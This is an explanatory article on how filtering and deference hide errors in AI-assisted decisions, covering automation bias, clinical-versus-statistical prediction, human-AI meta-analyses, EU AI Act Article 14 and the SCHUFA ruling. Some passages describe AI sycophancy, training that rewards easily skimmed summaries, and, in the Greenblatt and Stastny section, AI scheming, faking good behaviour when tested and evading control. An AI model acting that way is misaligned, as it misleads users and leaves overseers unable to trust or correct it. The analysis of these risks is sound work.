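# Filtered information and deference in AI-assisted decisions

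## How errors in AI-assisted decisions come to light

In an AI-assisted decision, a person or organisation acts on the output of an AI system, such as a risk score, a ranked shortlist, a summary of a file or a suggested diagnosis. The person usually makes the final decision, but she learns about the case largely from what the system selects, and about the system largely from what the organisations behind it choose to report. If she also follows its advice without judging for herself, the disagreements and outcomes that would expose its errors may never appear. Researchers disagree on how serious this problem is and how to remedy it.

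The *decision-maker* is the person or body that acts on an AI system's output and answers for the decision. The *developer* is the organisation that builds and trains the system. The *operator* runs it in a given setting and reports on how it performs. For example, a bank that licenses a credit model from a software firm is an operator, and its loan officers are decision-makers. To correct a mistake, any of them needs a *corrective signal*, meaning information that an output or decision was wrong. The information must reach someone able to act on it, so a complaint that nobody reads does not count.

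### One loan, from application to outcome

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) set out the chain formally in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, with a loan as one of their examples. The bank wants to know an applicant's real ability to repay, θ, which nobody can observe directly. It uses a set of features x, such as a credit score, as imperfect proxies for θ. A trained model turns x into a prediction ŷ of whether the applicant will repay. In a fully automated system, the bank lends if and only if ŷ meets a threshold. If the bank lends, the true outcome y appears some time later, and the pair (x, y) can join the data for retraining the model.

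A human decision-maker can also use outside information, which Pagan and colleagues label z, for example from a call to the applicant's employer or a letter explaining a missed payment. A loan officer who stops consulting z and no longer reads x herself is in effect only applying the threshold rule.

Someone could notice an error at nearly every step in this process. The credit file may list a debt that the applicant paid off years ago, which she would spot if she saw the file. The developer can test the model on past loans with known outcomes, which catches the kinds of error those loans contain.

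*Filtering* is any selection, ranking, summarising, delay or omission that changes what reaches a decision-maker, such as a loan officer. It can be useful, as when a system summarises a 200-page file. But Tony Bader, a company executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that if the system has already ranked the options and set the default, much of the choice is made before anyone clicks "approve". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can shape a person's judgement by shifting her attention and confidence, even while she remains responsible for the final decision. Conversational systems add another filter, *sycophancy*, which is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An officer who reveals that she likes an applicant may get a more favourable summary.

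The officer's manager sees no individual files and depends on the operator's reports of default rates, complaints and disagreements with the model. The operator may average these over all branches or send them six months late. It may also *redact* the reports, which means removing passages before publishing them or passing them on.

The usual safeguard in AI-assisted decisions is a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. That person can *override* the system by deciding against its recommendation, which leaves a trace that others can check later. *Deference* leaves no such trace. It means accepting an AI output in place of one's own judgement, rather than merely weighing it as evidence. Lange (2025) makes the same distinction in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Under what he calls AI Preemptionism, the output replaces the user's own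 reasons, while on a "total evidence" view it is added to them. Deference can be a considered policy, but *automation bias* is a lapse, the tendency to follow a wrong automated output or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Many experiments have documented this bias.

The remaining way to discover errors is *outcome feedback*, which means learning afterwards what happened in the case. The bank can see its mistake when it lends and the borrower defaults, but if it refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank therefore accumulates *selective labels*, data that show the true outcome only for cases where earlier decisions allowed someone to observe it.

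Even an observed outcome can mislead. Pagan and colleagues identify five things that a decision can feed back into: who applies next time, the applicant's actual circumstances, the measured features, the outcome, and the data for retraining. A decision affects the outcome when, for example, a model marks a borrower as risky and the bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If she defaults, the prediction looks correct even though the higher rate may have contributed to the default.

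### Who notices in practice

Public records suggest that the organisation running an AI system is rarely the one to find its failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, errors that operators find and quietly fix seldom reach a public database, so the true share found internally is probably higher.

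*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers a smaller collection and reports a more even split. Of its 36 verifiable public incidents, 19 (53%) had triggered no monitoring alert, and people found them through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines a single AI system in daily use, whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of its failures. Silent failures were most often found by a person looking at the product as a user would. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that human observers caught about 70% of 22 incidents and the tests caught roughly none. The figure for the tests is partly circular, since the collection consists of failures that they had missed. The 70% is more informative, but it comes from one system.

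When somebody catches an error before it does harm, others could learn from it without suffering the consequences. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AI has no widely adopted system for recording such near misses.

### A signal that gets lost and a signal that nobody makes

Suppose a credit model underrates seasonal workers. Loan officers at one bank notice and write their objections into the files. But the operator filters these out of the quarterly report, which gives only the overall default rate, so the manager who could act on the problem never hears of it.

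At another bank, the officers approve whatever the model proposes, so they have no objections to report. The seasonal workers the bank turned away have no loans, so they also have no repayment record that could show that the model was wrong. Even if the operator published every document it holds, the manager would still find nothing wrong.

The two banks need different remedies. An auditor or a court can uncover buried objections. The bank that defers has to create new evidence, because no disclosure rule can recover a judgement that nobody made. It could run a *random audit*, which is a full check of randomly chosen cases, regardless of the AI system's output. Or it could keep a *holdout set* of cases that it decides without the AI system, so that it can still measure the system's effect and accuracy.

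Filtering and deference reinforce each other. An officer who sees only a smooth summary has little to object to, and a manager who hears no objections has little reason to give officers more time per file. This loop may extend to training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. If a developer counts a tired overseer's quick approvals as success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, making the next overseer's approval an even weaker check. This is a proposed mechanism, not a measured effect, but it requires no bad intent. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and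 Kasneci, 2026) treats the general pattern as a distinct class of hazard, in which failures "degrade correction" by weakening the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught them.

### What a rising agreement rate can hide

Deference can look like good performance. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer judges every case for herself and is right 90% of the time. She disagrees with the system on 45 of its 50 errors and, mistakenly, on 95 of the 950 cases it got right. She therefore agrees with the system 86% of the time, and 45 of her 140 disagreements are correct.

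If she instead simply accepts the output in 90% of cases, regardless of difficulty, and judges the other 10% as well as before, about 14 disagreements remain, of which 4 or 5 are correct. Agreement rises to 98.6%. The system still makes 50 errors, but a manager who treats agreement as a measure of quality sees an improvement of more than 12 percentage points, and probably faster work too. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that throughput can improve while the vigilance needed to catch later errors declines.

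The manager's trouble is that he has one number and three unknowns. Write e for the system's error rate, r for the reviewer's accuracy and a for the share of outputs that she accepts unexamined. Then

disagreement rate = (1 − a) × [e × r + (1 − e) × (1 − r)].

With e = 0.05, r = 0.9 and a = 0.9, this gives 1.4%, or 14 disagreements per 1,000 decisions. But a system that errs only 4 times in 1,000, paired with a diligent reviewer who is right 99% of the time, produces about the same number. Kasneci and Kasneci note that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial. Deference also makes it harder to notice when the system gets worse. If its errors double from 50 to 100 per 1,000, disagreements rise from 140 to 180 with an attentive reviewer but only from 14 to 18 with a deferring one, a change that could easily be attributed to chance.

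The attentive reviewer is still less accurate than the system. If she overrode it every time she disagreed, she would correct 45 errors but introduce 95 new ones, leaving 100 wrong decisions, compared with 50 for the system alone. If she deferred in 90% of cases, about 55 decisions would be wrong. Her disagreements are useful for finding errors, because a careful second look at the 140 cases where she disagreed would turn up 45 of the system's 50 errors.

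*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require an independent judgement from reviewers before showing them the system's recommendation, and that they audit a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system for rubber-stamping. In the example, the manager could not tell from the agreement rate alone whether the reviewer judges for herself or defers. A random check of 200 agreements would find about one system error if she judges for herself and about nine if she defers.

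The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, so that she is right 90% of the time whether or not the system is wrong. This assumption is often false. Both may find the same unusual cases difficult, and both may be working from the same incomplete file. In the worst case, all 50 of the system's errors fall among the reviewer's own 100. She then disagrees with the system 50 times, is wrong every time, and catches none of its errors, although her overall accuracy is still 90%. In the best case, a reviewer who is especially good at the kinds of cases the system gets wrong could catch all 50.

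Exposure to the output can itself create the dependence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers on items where its confidence was low adopted its wrong answers more often than not. For a sense of realistic numbers, experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. Applied to the same 1,000 cases, those rates leave more than half of the system's errors unnoticed:

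| Reviewer | Disagreements | Of which correct | Agreement | System errors unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case, independent errors | 140 | 45 | 86% | 5 |
| Accepts 90% of outputs unexamined | about 14 | 4 or 5 | 98.6% | 45 or 46 |
| Judges every case, shares all the system's errors | 50 | 0 | 95% | 50 |
| Catches errors at the rates in *EduPanel* | 117 | 22 | 88.3% | 28 |

### An old problem and a present dispute

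*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the problem of monitoring automated systems in industrial plants and on flight decks, long before today's AI. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the worker, then asks the worker to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the computer makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than the worker can, so he cannot check them in real time. The knowledge he would need develops only through use and feedback on whether it works. Monitors who had once run the plant by hand were relying on skills that their successors would lack. Requiring the worker to keep a log would not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

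Bainbridge also saw that automation can hide its own failure. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault holds the readings steady until the fault is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight requires. The loan officer is in one respect worse placed than Bainbridge's plant worker, because a failing chemical process eventually becomes obvious, while an applicant the bank wrongly refused may never appear in its data.

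Some argue that people should follow whichever judge has the better record, because mixing in their own weaker opinion lowers accuracy. Lange summarises this argument but rejects its strong form. The reviewer whose overrides doubled the error count supports it. Others hold that a person must check the system, or that an institution must, because individuals tire and conform. Some are more alarmed and think lost feedback can accumulate across a whole society until nobody can correct course, perhaps with catastrophic results. Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions: whether people notice when the AI is wrong, whether outcomes still reveal errors once people follow its advice, whether AI systems report faithfully what they find and do, and whether developers and operators pass on bad news. Someone who trusts outcomes to expose mistakes in time will see deference as fairly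 safe, while someone who doubts that any of these four checks works will see it as reckless.

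## The view that people should follow the more accurate system

Some people think we should follow whichever judge has the better record. On this view, deferring to an accurate AI system is good practice, and a person who insists on her own judgement is the more likely source of error. The evidence for this view is much older than today's AI.

### Statistical rules and experts

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in the 1920s to predict which prisoners in Illinois would reoffend after release on parole. Burgess gave each man a 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

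Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the scores. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, compared with 51% for the scores. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the scores gave a prediction for every man.

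The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an expert's informal judgement or a rule based on past frequencies predicts better when both have the same information, and concluded that the rule would never do worse. Later reviews largely support this. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. According to Recht, experts were substantially better in fewer than 6% of the comparisons in that review, and nearly half were close to a tie. When the two methods are nearly tied, the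 rule is still the better choice in practice because adding up scores costs less than a psychiatrist's time.

Meehl limited his conclusion to questions with a short list of possible answers and information in a form that a machine can read. He also compared experts and formulas by their average accuracy over many cases. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed doing away with them.

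Recht argues that under these conditions the rule outperforms the expert almost by definition. Among people whose files contain the same data, some share q will reoffend. Since the files don't distinguish these people, the prediction with the best average score depends only on q. A rule that estimates q well is therefore hard to beat unless the expert knows something that is not in the file.

Meehl's example of such knowledge is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% figure. Meehl accepted this, but he also wanted to count how often experts are right when they say that a case is an exception.

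Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 80 of them will repay. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone makes 80 correct predictions. A loan officer follows the rule except for ten applicants whom she expects to default. If k of the ten do default, she makes 70 + 2k correct predictions, so she beats the rule only if more than five of her ten exceptions are right. If she picked the ten at random, about two would be right.

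Likewise, for any yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding a system improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The attentive reviewer in the earlier example does not meet this condition, because she was right in only 45 of her 140 disagreements with the system.

### Adding a person to the system

Meehl compared experts with rules, but many organisations now combine the two by showing a person the AI's output and letting her decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. To pool results from very different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their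 standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| People using AI, compared with | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
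| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did somewhat better than either alone, although this gain could be due to chance.

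The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that ran several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When they classified images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check adds most where the AI is the weaker judge, which is where an organisation has least reason to use AI.

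These results support the view, with some caveats. The baseline is strict because it is the better of the two once the results are known, while an organisation has to choose beforehand. The effects also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI. Their pooled result was positive (g = +0.22), though too uncertain to rule out zero. The problem may therefore be that both judge the whole case, rather than that people have nothing to add.

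Most of those experiments were done before generative AI was widely used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People using generative AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 171 effect sizes, from studies that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

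Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. They also note that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

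### Counting the same test twice

It may seem odd that accurate advice can make a decision worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain it by splitting the effect of the advice into two parts:

benefit of AI advice = value of its information − penalty for misusing it.

The value of the information is how much the advice would reduce a person's expected error if she combined it perfectly with what she already knows. A very accurate AI can add almost nothing if it reads the same X-ray that an expert radiologist has already read. The penalty is how far the person's actual judgement falls from the best one she could have made with the same information. If the penalty is larger than the value, she would have done better without the advice.

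The misuse they study is *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor can make this mistake with a single blood test. Suppose 10% of her patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a positive test multiplies the odds by nine. After a positive test the odds are even, and she puts the risk at 50%.

The AI has seen the same test and also the patient's history, which the doctor has not read. Histories are either reassuring or worrying. A reassuring history is three times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones, and a worrying history is three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. This patient's history is reassuring, so the AI correctly reports a risk of 25%.

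The doctor should now lower her estimate from 50% to 25%. Instead, she treats the AI's 25% as a second warning because it is well above the usual 10%, and so counts the blood test twice. The AI's odds of 1 to 3 are three times the starting odds of 1 to 9, so she multiplies her own even odds by three and raises her estimate to 75%.

| Among 200 patients with a positive test | Reassuring history | Worrying history |
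|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Actually ill | 25 | 75 |
| Doctor's estimate without the AI | 50% | 50% |
| AI's estimate | 25% | 75% |
| Doctor's estimate when she counts the test twice | 75% | 96% |

The score for these estimates is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), averaged over the 200 patients, so lower is better. The doctor alone scores 0.25 and the AI scores 0.19, so its information could lower her score by 0.06. But double counting adds about 0.15 to that 0.19, and she ends up at 0.34, worse than if she had never seen the advice. She would have done best by copying the AI's number.

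Copying is best here only because the doctor has no information that the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues also give an example in which the two use separate evidence. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the probability of illness is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the probability is 83.1%. If the doctor simply repeated the AI's verdict, their agreement would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 6.5%.

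What matters, then, is how much of the evidence they share. Amin and colleagues write λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance, with τ₀ for what anyone would believe beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. A person who ignores the overlap entirely benefits from the advice only if

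τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

If less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, the right-hand side is negative, and even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm. If τ₀ and τ_H are equal and three quarters of the AI's evidence is shared, the AI's advice helps the doctor only if the AI is more accurate than she is. An AI accurate enough to help her does even better on its own than she does with its advice.

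Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. That conclusion is too strong even for their own model, because the AI may lack much of the evidence, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, and its accuracy could level off before it reaches the threshold. They have also not yet measured λ in real settings. In the model, a person who uses the advice perfectly always adds something, so the case for leaving people out depends entirely on their misusing it. An interface that showed the doctor what the history alone implied would weaken that case.

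### Replacing one's reasons or weighing the verdict

Philosophers had a similar debate about human experts. Lange takes the *track-record argument* from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, people should replace their own reasons with a better judge's verdict instead of mixing the two. Double counting strengthens the argument, because the doctor has to know which evidence the AI's estimate already includes to weigh it properly, but she can copy the estimate without knowing that.

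Lange objects that people may assume a system that is usually right has taken into account information it never received. A patient may mention a new drug that is not in her record, and the doctor may assume that the AI factored it in. AI systems also show little of the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal an unreliable human expert. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained verdict is left without any understanding of the case.

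His alternative is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions. In the doctor's case, they could look like this:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system, for example because the patient is a child and the tests covered only adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as repeated misreadings of scans from one machine.
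- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The doctor has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as the new drug.

If none of these applies, she defers. In ordinary cases, her decisions will match those of a doctor who always copies the AI. But she has to stay alert enough to notice the exceptions, and a doctor who has followed good advice for months may stop looking for them. The fourth condition is another example of Meehl's broken-leg problem. Lange does not say how often such independent reasons must be right. For simple yes-or-no questions, the loan calculation suggests more than half the time.

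Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this default. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect the four conditions. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close because they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

### Work that people cannot check

Meehl could count how many parolees reoffended, but no similar count exists for much of the work that AI systems may soon do, such as long-term strategy or AI safety research. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that people will have to defer on such work anyway, because organisations that insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind as AI systems become more capable. They also argue that past some level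 of capability, it stops being feasible to control a system that is working against its overseers.

Greenblatt and Stastny use "full deference" to mean that AI systems do virtually all the work of building better successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People could still correct the systems and would still decide longer-run questions of value, such as how to govern the world. The post is mostly about a rushed situation, in which developers cannot get more time for safety work. In that case, Greenblatt and Stastny think the best strategy is probably to defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the minimum necessary. They don't argue for this claim, and they would much prefer more time, because deferring in a rush "poses huge risks".

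For the post's advice to apply, the systems must not be *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate. They must also serve people's interests on large, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and have sound judgement in fields that offer little feedback. Developers would test for these qualities by observing how the systems behave, but such tests can mislead if a system fakes good behaviour, acts differently because it recognises a test, or was trained on data that someone tampered with. The post mostly assumes that developers have already solved these problems, which may be much of the difficulty.

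Greenblatt and Stastny think the first systems could be imperfect and still good enough to improve the alignment and judgement of their successors, which would improve the next generation in turn. They tentatively put the chance of managing the risks at more than 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. They also admit that nobody really knows what counts as good enough or how hard such a start would be to achieve.

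This argument differs from Meehl's. He recommended the rule because it had beaten the experts on cases with known outcomes. Greenblatt and Stastny recommend deference because the alternatives may be worse, and they have to infer how a system will behave on tasks that people cannot check from how it behaves on tasks that they can. Even someone who finds Meehl's evidence overwhelming could reasonably doubt that inference.

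### When the track record goes out of date

A system with a good track record can still become less accurate. A credit model, for example, can be accurate when a bank installs it and get worse as the economy and the applicants change. Recht considers this the most worrying weakness of statistical prediction. He writes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their effectiveness within years.

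As the earlier example showed, deference can hide such a decline. It can also hide the point at which the reviewer should stop deferring. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 85%, below her own 90%. If she still judged every case herself, she would disagree with the system in about 220 of every 1,000 cases and be right in about 135 of those. Because that is more than half, the bank should now act on her overrides. But if she accepts 90% of outputs unexamined, only about 22 disagreements remain, and her manager may see nothing unusual. Neither of them knows that following the more accurate judge now means following her. She may also have lost some skill by then, since Recht warns that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to their apps lose expertise.

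A defender of deference can reply that case-by-case human judgement is not a good way to monitor a system. The bank can automatically compare predictions with repayments and watch for changes in the kinds of people who apply. It can also measure accuracy directly with a random audit or a holdout set. A loan officer can then keep following the system in every case while someone else checks whether she still should. This reply is consistent with Meehl, who wanted to judge experts by counting their successes, because it judges the rule in the same way.

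This reply is good where the right answer can be found with reasonable effort. A hospital, for example, can compare an AI's reading of a scan with a later biopsy. The reply is weaker for a parole board, which learns whether the people it released reoffended but not whether those it kept in prison would have. For the open-ended research and strategy that Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, an auditor may have no right answer to compare with the AI's.

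## The views that a person, or an institution, must check the system

Even people who think that loan officers should follow an accurate model need somebody to check the model. Many lawmakers give that job to a competent person who reviews each case before the decision takes effect. Critics reply that such reviewers catch too few errors to protect anyone. They want organisations to show, before using a system, that both the system and the people checking it are good enough.

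### Why have a person review each case

One reason for a person to check the system is that the person may have local knowledge the system lacks. For example, a loan officer may learn from a phone call that an applicant missed a payment because she was in hospital. Meehl's comparisons are not evidence against this, because the formula never had that information.

Another argument for having a person check the system is that someone is then responsible for the decision. A person who signs a refusal can explain it, and her employer or a court can ask whether the explanation is sound.

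Defenders of human review also point to the right to be heard, which lets an applicant explain that a debt in her file belongs to someone else with the same name.

Responsibility and the right to be heard matter even if the reviewer is less accurate than the system. A bank that let a model decide every case might make fewer mistakes overall, but the people it wronged would have nobody to respond to their complaints.

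### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made human review a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess credit or screen job applicants. The AI Act speaks of "providers" and "deployers", who are roughly the developers and operators. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

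- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it, although the law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If two reviewers were as accurate as the experts in *EduPanel*, made mistakes independently of each other and could each block a match, 31% of wrong matches would get through, compared with 56% for one reviewer. They would also block 19% of correct matches instead of 10%. If both missed exactly the same errors,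 56% of wrong matches would still get through.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they will begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

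Even when the duties apply, they may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the operator's workplace. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide how long a reviewer has for each file. The operator must choose reviewers with the necessary skills but has no duty concerning awareness.

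It is also hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much, because a regulator would need to know what she should have decided, and many decisions have no clear right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold both developers and operators accountable. Article 14 currently sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a system could have a working override button that nobody ever presses.

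### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a clerk make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness.

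A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

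If the court had accepted that division of labour, OQ could not have found out why she had a bad score. SCHUFA would not have owed her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because it would not have counted as making the decision. The lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

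The outcome depended on how lenders behaved. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, and a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding of fact. A bank whose officers often reach their own conclusions might fall outside the rule, but the judgment sets no percentage.

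To the court, it doesn't matter whether officers agree with the score because the model is excellent or because they have stopped thinking, since the score decides who gets a loan either way. A weakness of the test is that a bank could tell its officers to reverse a few low scores each month without examining any file more carefully. The remedy also relies on a human reviewer, so it protects an applicant only if that reviewer can find the mistake.

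### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green thinks governments expect too much of such reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, or require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

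An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Telling her she may disagree does not help her recognise when she should. Lawmakers can require meaningful review, but the agency still has to find a way to achieve it.

Green makes two objections. The first is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The second is that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, the policy makes an unreliable algorithm look safe and lets agencies and their vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. By this argument, an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none, because an agency might not have risked using the algorithm without one.

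In his view, reviewing a decision afterward does not solve the problem either. The person affected must still find the error and pursue it, and the official who reconsiders her case may rely on the same output as the first official.

He proposes instead that an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. For a system that flags possible benefit fraud, the agency might give caseworkers old files containing known errors and measure how many they catch while seeing the system's advice. If they caught only one in five, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard.

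Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Under most current policies, an agency can assume that its reviewers are effective until someone shows otherwise, and that task often falls to a claimant who has never seen the algorithm.

Green's proposal is for government. A private bank has no electorate to approve its system, so a regulator would have to give approval instead. Public approval also protects unpopular groups poorly, since voters may welcome a harsh system that targets benefit claimants. A justification written before launch cannot cover errors that appear only when the economy or the applicants change.

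### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent an error may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the reviewer's position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had little control over what the technology did.

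One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Staff shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and a minor fault became a serious accident. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Staff had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident.

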